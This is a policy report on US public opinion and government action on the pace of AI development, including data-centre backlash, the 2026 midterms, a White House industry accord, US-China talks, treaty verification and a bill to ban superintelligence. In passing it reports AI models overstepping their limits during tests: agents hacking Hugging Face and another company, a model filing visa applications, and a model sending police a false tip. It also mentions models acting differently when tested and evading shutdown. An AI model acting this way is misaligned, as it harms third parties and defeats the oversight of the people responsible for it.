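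Data centres are large buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. In August 2026, survey researchers asked 1,000 Americans whether they would accept one in their community, and 65% opposed it. Asked to explain in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% the cost of utilities. Only 13% expressed distrust of AI or the industry, the researchers reported in The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026).

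Someone can oppose a data centre and still want AI to advance. Among supporters of President Trump's MAGA movement, nearly 55% wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress worked on rules, but 40% opposed a data centre within 10 miles of their home and 29% supported one, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026). Slowing AI development would not necessarily satisfy opponents of data centres, because a company can pause its research and still build data centres to serve customers.

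### Parties and age groups

Democrats are more worried than Republicans, and the gap may have widened during 2026. In a YouGov poll in late May, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In an AP-NORC poll in September, the figures were 76% and 54% (Pointer, 2026, *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*). By then Trump had opposed a slowdown, and some Republicans may have followed him. However, the two polls used different methods, and CBS reported that month that views did not closely follow party.

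Majorities of both Democrats and Republicans think AI is moving too fast, whatever the size of the gap between them. They disagree more about what to do about it. In Fox's May poll, six in ten Democrats wanted to coordinate AI regulation with other countries, while six in ten Republicans wanted the United States to act alone.

The evidence on age is inconsistent. AP-NORC found that 70% of people under 30 were concerned about the pace, compared with 60% of those aged 60 and over. But YouGov found younger adults slightly more satisfied, as 28% of those under 45 called the pace about right, compared with 18% of older adults. On jobs, Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found Generation Z the most pessimistic, while CBS News (2026) found younger people somewhat less likely than older ones to expect losses.

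Fox's polls suggest that part of the explanation may be that some young voters want AI to slow down but don't trust the government to slow it. In December 2025, voters under 30 were more likely than those over 65 to favour careful development. Younger voters preferred to let the technology industry monitor its own products, while voters over 65 preferred Congress to take charge. In May 2026, voters under 30 were less likely than those over 65 to think government regulation was urgent (69% compared with 84%).

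A politician who proposes a slowdown can expect voters to agree with the aim but disagree about who should regulate AI. Fox found them split between the industry (28%), state governments (26%) and Congress (24%). In the AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither party to handle AI, and each party was trusted by less than a quarter.

### Surveys outside the United States

International surveys have covered regulation and trust more than the speed of AI development. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, cites a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries. In the median country, 53% of respondents trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, 37% trusted the United States and 27% trusted China.

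People's confidence in their government's ability to regulate AI varies widely by country. In a 17-country study that KPMG published in February 2023, 86% of people in China were confident, compared with 49% in the United States and 45% in Britain, Axios reported. Across all 17 countries, 71% thought regulation was necessary. The figures are old, and people under an authoritarian government may hesitate to criticise it to a pollster. The figures also do not show whether people in China would want a slowdown, which matters to American supporters of an international agreement.

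### Open letters and street protests

Polls include people who may never have thought about the subject. People who sign letters or join protests care more, but they are not typical of the public.

Two texts from 2023 started the current campaign. In March the Future of Life Institute published a letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. More than 33,700 people signed it, according to Sentience Institute's *AI Policy Insights from the AIMS Survey*, but no pause followed. Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, issued a single sentence that began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". It compared the danger with pandemics and nuclear war but proposed no specific measures, so some company leaders who had not signed the pause letter, including Altman and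 Amodei, could endorse it.

The institute's Statement on Superintelligence, released in October 2025, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was significant public approval and broad scientific agreement that it could be built and controlled safely (*Coalition Calls for Ban on Superintelligent AI Development Amid Safety Fears*). The signatories included five Nobel laureates, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Meghan Markle, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. Transformer's publisher receives money from the institute.

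The institute released its poll of 2,000 Americans alongside the statement. The institute's executive director, Anthony Aguirre, argued that developers had never asked humanity for permission and that the institute had (Future of Life Institute). The poll covered only Americans, and it suggests that public approval was lacking in the United States. The statement set no threshold for approval and did not say who would measure it. In July 2026, employees of the leading companies published their own, more cautious statement.

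Protesters have asked for more than those employees did. On 21 March 2026, a crowd rallied outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco, then marched to xAI's office to call for a pause in AI development, as a Reuters photograph records. The march shows that some people care enough to protest, but it is poor evidence of how many others agree.

### The November 2026 midterm elections

In an exit poll from the November 2026 US midterms, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial" (23%) or "major" (33%) factor in their vote for Congress. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) concluded in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that voters appeared to have given legislators a mandate to address AI policy.

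Because the question combined AI with data centers, it is hard to say what the mandate is for. The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* describes the factor as "AI and data centers", while CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) calls it "AI data centers". A voter worried only about electricity bills could have given the same answer as one worried only about extinction. A voter who wanted more data centers could have given it too, but there cannot have been many, since 76% opposed a new one in their community (Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*).

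The polling company SSRS ran the exit poll for a group of news organisations, according to Asianet Newsable's *Voters Send Sharp Warning As Economic Anxiety Shapes Outcomes* (2026). Reports of the result by several television networks therefore do not independently confirm it.

Voters in the exit poll could rate several factors as crucial or major, and nearly nine in ten gave the cost of living one of those ratings. Before the election, AP-NORC had also found that the economy and living costs ranked well ahead of AI among voters' concerns (EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026)). The exit poll is good evidence that AI and its data centers had become a national election issue, but weak evidence that voters chose candidates in order to slow AI development.

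CBS found that a majority of voters thought AI did more harm than good, and that these voters tended to oppose data centres in their community. Those who expected AI to help society were more open to them. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the Alliance for Secure AI, said data centres stood for both rising energy prices and voters' fear of losing their jobs to AI. Data centres are also one of the few parts of the industry that a town can vote to keep out.

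Voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on restricting data centres, more than half of them in Ohio, and sided against the industry in all but one, according to a count by Ballotpedia and CNBC. Another tracker counted 33 restrictive measures as passed or leading late on election night, with about a dozen uncounted. Some measures banned data centres outright, while others imposed a temporary halt, limited energy use or only advised officials. The measures often reached the ballot because residents were already angry, so the results do not represent the whole country.

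In Texas and Georgia, Democrats who had campaigned partly on halting data centre construction won governorships their party had not held for decades. The August survey found that opponents of data centres were more likely to support Democratic candidates for Congress, even after accounting for party, ideology and demographics. This does not establish that the issue won votes, since people may also adopt the views of a candidate they already like. Most people who voted Republican also opposed data centres in their area.

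Townhall's *Want to Stop Building Data Centers?* (2026), a conservative opinion piece, argues that Americans' behaviour contradicts what they tell pollsters. One in four uses AI every day and about 60% had used it in the past six months, which the article treats as demand for more data centres. The argument has some force, because customers' money pays for the computing power the race depends on. But using today's chatbots doesn't mean that someone wants much more powerful ones next year or accepts a data centre next door.

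Candidates have been more willing to oppose a data center than to support a pause in AI development. In August, Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) reported that likely Democratic presidential candidates had avoided saying whether they backed Sanders's proposed pause.

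## The White House, China and the case against slowing down

President Trump has taken a clear position on the question that likely Democratic candidates avoided. On 29 September 2026 he promised he would "never stifle" AI's growth, and said the contest with China would have a winner and a loser but no "second place", according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. Later that day he signed a voluntary safety accord with the heads of six companies. His administration has since told AI companies that they must report incidents, but the accord does not limit how fast they develop AI.

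### The case against slowing down

The main argument against slowing down is that the United States cannot make China pause by pausing itself. If Chinese developers carried on, they would catch up and then lead, and the Chinese government would decide what safeguards the most powerful systems had. The United States would have given up its lead without reducing the danger of losing control, because a system that escapes its operators is no less dangerous if it was built in China. Trump has put the argument as "Whoever wins AI wins", according to Business Standard. His administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called winning the race a national security and economic imperative, according to GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance*.

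The case against a pause depends heavily on the size of the American lead over China. On 26 September Trump put it at "at least a year, maybe a year and a half" and said the country would not be "putting on brakes" (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). Public models suggest a lead closer to three months. If that is right, a six-month American pause would leave the United States three months behind. If Trump is right, it would still be six to twelve months ahead, so his own estimate weakens his case against a short pause.

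Both calculations assume that Chinese developers would keep up their present speed. They might slow down if they depend on distillation as heavily as some American officials believe, because they would soon run out of better American models to learn from. But they would still have their own researchers and chips, and they would no longer need to copy anyone once they had caught up.

Cyber defence is another reason not to slow down. Defenders have to find and repair weaknesses in software before attackers exploit them, and the best tool for this is a model at least as good as the attackers' own. During a pause in training, defenders could still use their existing models, and would have more time with them as long as attackers had nothing better. But a hostile state that ignored the pause would soon have a better model, so this argument also depends on what rivals do.

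Delay would also postpone the benefits. Trump expects "unbelievable growth" from AI, and AP notes that spending on data centres has already sped up the economy and lifted share prices. If advanced AI would bring equal benefits in each of the next 50 years, a one-year delay would lose a fiftieth of them, or 2%. The delay would be worthwhile only if it reduced the chance of a catastrophe that wiped out all the benefits, and did so by more than two percentage points. Someone who puts that chance at 20%, and thinks a year of safety research could halve it, should accept the delay, but someone who puts it at 1% should refuse, because the delay could reduce it by one point at most. The calculation also gives no extra weight to people who would lose more than others, such as a patient who dies in the year before a cure arrives.

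Trump appears to be well below the 1%. He has repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax", and he blamed "negative forces" for the concerns that followed Amodei's call for pacing, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* (2026). The China argument does not depend on believing that the warnings are a hoax. Amodei takes the danger seriously and also wants to keep advanced chips out of China so that democracies have time to spare.

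### Replies to the China argument

People who argue against slowing down treat superintelligence as a weapon that obeys whoever builds it first. If neither country knows how to control it, the winner gains nothing, and rushing makes both countries more likely to build it before they can control it. Chinese officials can also make the same argument about the United States. When Trump says there is no second place, he gives Beijing a reason to believe that the United States would never stop and that China shouldn't either. Alex Pascal, who heads the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told AP that reducing the risks requires legal liability, regulation and "fundamentally changing the race dynamics".

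Supporters of a slowdown mostly want one that binds China too. The claim that China would refuse is a prediction that the United States has done little to test. In February 2026 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science and technology office, promoted the "rejection of global governance" in favour of national sovereignty over AI in a speech in India (White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026)). China might have a reason to accept a limit on both countries, since it would at least stop the American lead from growing.

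The United States could also make a pause conditional. For example, it could delay the next round of training for three months and extend the pause only if China stopped comparable work and allowed inspections. If China refused, the United States would have lost three months, which would be tolerable if it led by a year but very serious if it led by only three months. It would still have learned something about China, at a time when each side is guessing about the other.

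### What China has said and done

CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* reported that Xi Jinping took a more measured line than Trump during his state visit to Washington in September, saying that AI must develop under human control. China has endorsed such language for years. In 2023 it signed the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries and the European Union warned that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. In November 2024 Xi agreed with President Biden that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

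China also regulates AI at home. Since 2023, it has required companies offering generative AI that could sway public opinion to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. These rules suggest that Beijing could hold back a model if it wanted to, but they are weak evidence that it worries about losing control of an AI system, because many of them concern political content. Beijing could also promise a pause without waiting for a divided legislature to approve it.

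Some Chinese developers have also made safety promises. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, Zhipu joined Western companies in pledging not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep severe risks below a set threshold. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed domestic safety commitments that December. These promises are voluntary, and the main Chinese developers continue to release open-weight models.

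China publicly accepts that AI could escape human control and is willing to talk about it, but none of this amounts to an offer to slow down. Since 2017, the Chinese government has aimed to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.

At their September summit, China and the United States agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). Economic officials had already discussed sharing information on risks and giving early warning of threats (Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*). The White House said the two leaders had also agreed to use the term "super intelligence", which Trump prefers because he thinks "artificial" sounds fake (The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication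 channel* (2026)), but Xinhua's announcement used "artificial intelligence".

If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese network, as OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face, officials could use an incident channel to tell Beijing that a test had gone wrong before anyone there mistook it for an attack by the US government. But the company would have to notice the break-in first. OpenAI discovered its agents' role a week after the break-in ended, and Anthropic took about seven months to find one of its incidents. The channel also does nothing to slow development, and Trump made clear that he wanted to go no further. "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading," he said three days after the summit's results came out.

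### Federal action before the accord

Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. It sets up a voluntary system in which the government examines frontier models before their public release, apparently in response to the newest models' hacking abilities (Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026)). It also directs security agencies to prioritise AI-enabled cyber defence, creates a clearinghouse for AI cybersecurity and calls for classified benchmarks for testing models, according to a summary in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies (*Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026)).

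Unlike Amodei's proposal of the same month, the order gives the government no power to block a model that fails review. A developer can decline the review, or submit a model and release it regardless of what the reviewers find.

The public does not know what the reviewers look for either. On 9 September a coalition of advocates asked Trump to release the framework behind the reviews, in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). They objected to a confidential process that gives the government priority access to frontier models. There is a reasonable case for keeping some tests secret, since a published hacking test could help attackers or let developers train their models to pass it. That does not justify hiding who conducts a review, which dangers it covers or what happens when a model does badly.

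The government has also used compulsion. Temporary export controls took Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline after the June order, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 also faced limits. Export controls restrict who may receive a technology, so they can interrupt a company's sales overnight but don't stop it from training the next model.

### The White House accord

The companies largely wrote the commitments they signed in the accord. Mark Zuckerberg came up with the idea and discussed it with House Speaker Mike Johnson when they sat together at the state dinner for Xi. He then talked to Jensen Huang of Nvidia and circulated a draft. Huang gathered support among the other executives, and administration officials helped shape the text (Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*).

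Six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump on 29 September: Zuckerberg for Meta, Huang for Nvidia, Amodei for Anthropic, Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI (now part of SpaceX) and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch where the executives agreed to it, but neither company signed.

The accord calls for every company that trains and deploys frontier models to set up four layers of controls. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces most of its text.

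| Layer | What the company agrees to do | What the accord leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, and make sure they do not hack into systems in unintended ways | What result should delay or stop a model |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | How far the team must be independent of the developers |
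| External auditor or evaluator | Let an outsider assess whether the controls work | Who qualifies, what the auditor may see and whether anyone publishes the findings |
| Board committee | Have independent directors receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems | How soon, and what happens if it does not |

The accord sets no penalties and originally had no timetable. It does not limit the speed of development, and economic modelling suggests that audits alone would not slow the race. Trump called it "morally binding". According to the text, it may make sense "over time" to turn the four steps into law. Some of the companies were already taking some of the steps, AP noted, and President Biden had obtained voluntary safety commitments from a similar group in 2023.

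The wording of the third layer may cause more trouble than the missing penalties. The auditor assesses whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", not whether they are good enough, so a weak control could pass. OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert in June, and staff then let the test continue. An auditor who checked only the tool would have found it working.

The accord does not define independence either. Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, points out that two companies could meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality (Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*). A developer could have its controls audited by the firm that designed them, or exclude the largest risks from the audit. Desai proposes minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties, and reports that state what the auditor did not examine. Her firm sells accredited audits and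 would gain from such rules, but the accord would not prevent the abuses she describes.

The signatories also promised to meet regularly to agree on standards. The law firm Crowell & Moring warns that this could raise antitrust concerns and reports that plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development.

### Carrying out the accord

On 4 October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with senior officials from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the federal personnel office. Its report on AI's risks and opportunities is due within 120 days, in February 2027. At its first official meeting, on 15 October, the force commissioned a study from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability" (Gold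 (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*), although Trump calls the danger from AI a hoax.

The force took a harder line within a week of its creation. Anthropic had told the government that one of its models, during testing, had submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them, and an official said the model had not hacked its systems. Another Anthropic model had sent police in Philadelphia a false tip about an unsolved murder. On 9 October the force said that companies must report such incidents immediately and repair the harm, and that this was "not optional" (Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*).

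The statement of 9 October did not say what would happen to a company that stayed silent. Clayton said on 17 October that Americans wanted to know "the government is the cop on the beat", and that a developer whose product hacks a website is responsible for it. But MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that the task force was still considering mandatory reporting rules at that point. The statement looks more like a strong demand than a legal duty. Even so, a company that depends on the government for contracts and export licences may not want to risk staying silent.

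The accord had no deadlines for nine weeks, until officials met the signatories on 3 December and announced the first ones. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and it "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). The pledges are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026).

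Auditors may therefore start work a month before they have any minimum standards to audit against. The companies will write those standards themselves.

As of early December, it was too soon to say whether any signatory had kept or broken the accord. Some outside scrutiny was already under way, but the White House had little to do with it. METR had begun working with Anthropic's internal data in August, seven weeks before the executives' lunch.

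### Agreements between governments

Proposals for an international agreement differ mainly in how much they would limit AI development. The incident channel would not limit it at all. Amodei wants democracies to agree among themselves first, then seek whatever verifiable agreements they can get with authoritarian governments. "Pacing the Frontier" calls for putting the means to slow down in place before anyone decides to use them. The most ambitious proposals would have states postpone superintelligence, possibly for decades, until they had working safeguards.

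Each further step in cooperation between states needs better checking. States could share incident reports largely on trust, because a country would gain little by filing a false one. A long pause would need close checking, since a country that secretly broke it could gain a decisive lead.

#### Counting chips

Chips are the easiest thing to count because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and the Dutch company ASML makes the only machines that can print their finest circuits. A treaty could require each chip to be recorded as it left the factory and its owner to report where it went. Inspectors would also need access to factories in China, which is building its own chip industry, and would have to find the millions of chips companies bought before the count began.

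Large data centres are hard to hide. If each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and other equipment, a centre with 100,000 chips needs 140 megawatts, enough for more than 100,000 American homes. Satellites can photograph the building, its cooling plant and its power lines. But a thousand chips need only 1.4 megawatts and would fit in an ordinary industrial building.

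Researchers keep finding ways to train AI with less computing power. If efficiency tripled every year, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 11,000 in two years. A fixed cap on chips would therefore restrict training less each year. A treaty would have to lower the cap regularly or also restrict some of the research, which would be harder to check and much harder to accept.

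#### Checking what the chips do

Counting chips does not reveal whether they are training a new model or serving customers. Inspectors could find out by rerunning part of the work. A laboratory would divide a training run into short segments, save the model's parameters after each one and give inspectors a digital fingerprint of every saved copy, so that it could not alter the copies later. The inspectors would then choose segments at random, repeat the calculations on a computer that both sides trusted and compare the results.

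They would not need to repeat much. If a laboratory had falsified 5% of the segments and inspectors reran 60 of them, the chance of catching at least one false segment would be

1 − 0.95^60 = 95%

The computer could stay inside the laboratory and report only whether the results matched, which would protect the model from theft. This method cannot find work run on undeclared chips, so inspectors would still depend on the chip count, satellite images, intelligence agencies and employees willing to report a breach.

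Some proposals would build the monitoring into the chips, which would report their location or block unapproved work. Governments may reject this if it would let a foreign power watch or switch off their computers.

#### How good the checks would have to be

The history of arms control suggests that limits on training frontier models would be easier to verify than limits on improving algorithms. Under their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's bases and watched each other's factory gates. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme in breach of it. Training a frontier model, like building missiles, takes large equipment that can be counted, but improving an algorithm is more like developing biological weapons, because a small team can do it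 in a building that looks like any other.

Inspectors would need to catch only serious breaches, and to do so before the cheating country gained much from them. If they could detect a secret training run within two months, that country would gain at most about two months before the other side responded. A country with a one-year lead could accept that risk, but one with a three-month lead might not. If Trump's estimate of the American lead is right, the United States is unusually well placed to accept imperfect inspection. But each country would have to show the other something of its laboratories, and Trump has ruled that out because of the same lead: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

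## Bills to ban superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want the United States to stop developing superintelligence without waiting for China to do the same. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently outlaw superintelligence, pause the development of other advanced AI, and require companies to get federal approval before deploying an advanced system. It would probably also outlaw models that companies already sell. The bill had not become law by December 2026.

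Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the bill on 3 September, the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. They published only a summary at first and introduced the bill itself on 23 September.

### The sponsors' reasons

In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's Senate office, the sponsors argue that companies are already losing control of their models, citing incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. In Meta's case, which resembled Anthropic's, a configuration mistake during a test gave a model internet access, and the model hacked another company, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026). The sponsors also warn that people have used AI to create new viruses, and that similar work could lead to bioweapons capable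 of killing tens of millions.

The sponsors also argue that three companies have taken no meaningful steps to honour their promises. Meta had promised to "stop development" and OpenAI to "halt further development" if a model became too dangerous for the available safeguards, and Anthropic had made a similar promise in 2023. The criticism fits Anthropic better than OpenAI, since Anthropic replaced its promise with a weaker one in February. It is unfair to OpenAI, which had already paused some of its training that summer. But OpenAI decided for itself when to resume, and a law would take that decision away from the companies.

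### Two definitions of superintelligence

Sanders and Casar changed their definition of superintelligence between announcing the bill and introducing it. The first definition appears in their 3 September summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The second appears in their 23 September press release, which the Orlando Advocate reproduces in *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

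| | 3 September | 23 September |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with people | Capabilities "match or exceed" theirs | Capabilities exceed theirs |
| Breadth | "A broad range of domains or tasks" | "Most domains" |
| Systems that someone could easily modify to reach this level | Included | Not mentioned |
| Dangerous systems | Able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity | Able to destroy or disempower humanity |

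The new wording is much narrower. Suppose a model equals people in 60 out of 100 fields, exceeds them in 30 and does worse in 10. It would have counted as superintelligence under the September summary, because it matches or exceeds people in 90 fields, which is a broad range, but it would not under the later definition, because it exceeds them in only 30.

Neither wording specifies which people to compare the model with. On the Google DeepMind scale, a system that matches the median skilled adult is three levels below superintelligence, which requires outperforming every human. If the law compared a model with an average person, the model would count as superintelligent much earlier than it would on DeepMind's scale.

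The later definition is also close to OpenAI's definition of AGI, a system that outperforms people at "most economically valuable work". If the law had been in force in September, a prosecutor might have cited Greg Brockman's remark that OpenAI had reached AGI as evidence that the company had built a superintelligence. OpenAI could have replied that Brockman was giving a personal opinion, and that paid work is only part of what people can do with their minds.

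A system can also count as a superintelligence under the bill solely because of its dangerous capabilities. A model that was mediocre at most things but could design a pandemic capable of destroying humanity would be illegal, even if it followed instructions. The bill therefore covers deliberate misuse as well as loss of control, and Casar mentioned both "the wrong humans" and "rogue AI" when he introduced it.

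### Precursors to superintelligence

The bill would also ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that is not yet superintelligent but has even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic". According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical analysis in a libertarian magazine, the bill defines this as a characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six.

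The first trait on the list is "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Another is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. The sponsors have also said the bill targets AI that can design biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and AI that can subvert a shutdown order.

The ban on deployment covers a company's internal use of a model as well as its release to the public. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to sell, so a rule that applied only at release would not have covered it.

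The phrase "could lead to" is very broad, since better memory or longer reasoning could also lead to superintelligence. The list of six traits makes the law more predictable only if a court treats it as exhaustive.

### What would be illegal today

The ban on superintelligence itself would probably not cover Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the leading public models in November 2026. Neither clearly exceeds people in most fields. The earlier GPT-6 Astra, for which more scores are available, did much worse on office work than in mathematics. No published evidence shows that any of these models could disempower humanity.

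They would have more trouble with the ban on precursors. Anthropic reported that in August its systems completed 26% of its internal AI research and development with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% in March, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026). Whether this counts as the capacity to "automate" research depends on how a court reads the word. Anthropic's models have the trait if automating part of the process is enough, but not if the word means automating all of it, because people still supervise the work and do most of it.

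A court that chose the second reading would still have to consider whether the models "greatly accelerate" research. METR guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the doubling in Anthropic's pace. By that guess, Anthropic would have moved at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI, rather than twice, so AI made its progress about two-thirds faster. The guess is very uncertain, but Anthropic has also told investors that, based on what it expects from future models, it has met its own threshold for a "dramatic acceleration". Its lawyers would find it awkward to argue in court that its AI does not greatly accelerate research.

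The hacking trait is easier to establish, because Anthropic's and OpenAI's models have already broken into real companies during tests. The sponsors wrote in their September press release that existing models can hack into computers by circumventing restrictions and can automate research to build smarter AI. Reason concludes that, by the sponsors' account, the bill would outlaw the AI that frontier laboratories develop today.

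The bill would affect people well beyond the laboratories. Because it forbids possession, a business that had downloaded an open-weight model with a listed trait could be breaking the law by keeping it. The word "fund" might also cover investors, although a court could decide that buying a few shares in Anthropic is too remote from building a model.

The sponsors at least partly intend the bill to cover today's AI agents, though critics present this as a drafting flaw. Casar said the bill would "immediately halt" dangerous capabilities, including AI's capacity to develop new AI in place of people. Someone who thinks today's agents are already too dangerous would want the law to cover them. The bill's name is still misleading, because the bill would first affect products in ordinary use.

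A company might be able to keep a model by removing the forbidden trait, and the bill would have a new federal department supervise this work. The ability to hack would be one of the hardest traits to remove without ruining the product, because a programming assistant that can find a security flaw to repair it can usually find the same flaw for someone who wants to exploit it.

### The pause, the new department and approval

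The pause would apply to the most advanced systems, whether or not they had a listed trait. Unlike the ban on superintelligence, it would end once a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was running and had set safety rules and a process for reviewing models. Companies would then need the department's approval before deploying an advanced system, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

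Neither the sponsors' summary nor their press release gives an end date for the pause. Congress created the Department of Homeland Security in November 2002 and it opened two months later, but it was built largely from existing agencies. A Department of AI would have to hire people who understand frontier models, most of whom work for the companies it would regulate. It would then have to write its rules, and major federal rules often take more than a year. A pause of 18 months or two years seems more likely than one of six months.

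A president could shorten or prolong the pause by controlling how fast the department worked. Leaving the department unstaffed would keep the pause in force, so an administration that disliked regulation would do better to open it quickly and write weak rules. The pause would make companies stop for a while, but it wouldn't ensure that good rules were in place when they resumed.

The department's main tasks would be to monitor frontier systems for dangerous capabilities from development onward, supervise the removal of those capabilities, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence built despite the ban. Destroying a model means finding and deleting every copy of its parameters, which is feasible if one company holds them on its own servers but hopeless once thousands of people have downloaded them. In practice, the department would have to find a superintelligence before its developer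 released it or it copied itself elsewhere.

An advisory board of AI experts would give the department independent scientific advice but would not make the decisions. Sanders wants "the most knowledgeable scientists in our country" to develop the rules, but under the sponsors' description, the department could disregard the board's advice.

### Prison and the "corporate death penalty"

People who broke the law or tried to evade it could go to prison for up to 20 years. The sponsors compare this with existing penalties for developing nuclear weapons illegally. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk explains as forcing a company to dissolve permanently and cancelling its charter.

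Reason objects that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In American criminal law, a person is generally reckless if they know about a substantial risk and go ahead without a good reason. Covering recklessness matters because nobody can be sure what a training run will produce. If researchers tell an executive that the next model will probably be able to automate most AI research, and the executive approves the training run hoping they are wrong, any resulting violation would be reckless rather than intentional. If the law punished only intentional violations, companies would have a reason not to ask their researchers what a model might be able to do.

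A recklessness standard also gives careful developers some protection. If a company tested smaller versions first and found no sign of a forbidden trait, but the full-sized model turned out to have it, the company could argue that it had not ignored a known risk. After the incidents of 2026, however, few frontier developers could claim to be surprised by a model's hacking ability.

Dissolution may be too severe to use. Dissolving Anthropic would damage Amazon, Google and SpaceXAI, which are counting on its payments for computing power. Dissolving Google's parent company over one model would end a search engine and an email service that much of the world relies on. A penalty that a government is unlikely to impose deters less than a smaller one that it would impose. The prison terms are a more believable threat because they punish the people who made the decision.

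### Capabilities that are hard to measure in advance

Two weeks before the sponsors introduced their bill, Sam Raus opposed a ban in *It Wouldn’t Be Intelligent to Ban AI Superintelligence* (2026). He argued that no technical, scientific or legal definition can determine when a model has become superintelligent. The bill supplies a legal definition, but there is no agreed test for whether a model meets it, and a company could be dissolved depending on the result.

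How a model is tested could decide a case. GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, for example, was more than a third lower under the standard procedure than when the model could keep its reasoning between moves. Models may also behave differently in tests than in ordinary use, so a low score does not prove that a model lacks a capability.

The ban on development would also be hard to enforce, because a company discovers most of a model's abilities after training it. By the time a test showed that a system was illegal, the company would already have built it. The department could instead limit something inspectors can measure beforehand, such as the computing power used for training, but this would stop some harmless models too.

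Supporters draw the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty. They argue that if nobody can tell exactly where the dangerous level begins, the safest course is to stop well below it, as the precursor list would require. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a researcher in OpenAI's safety systems group, endorsed the bill, saying that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that people should not gamble on it. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, said the most likely outcome of the present path was an existential catastrophe.

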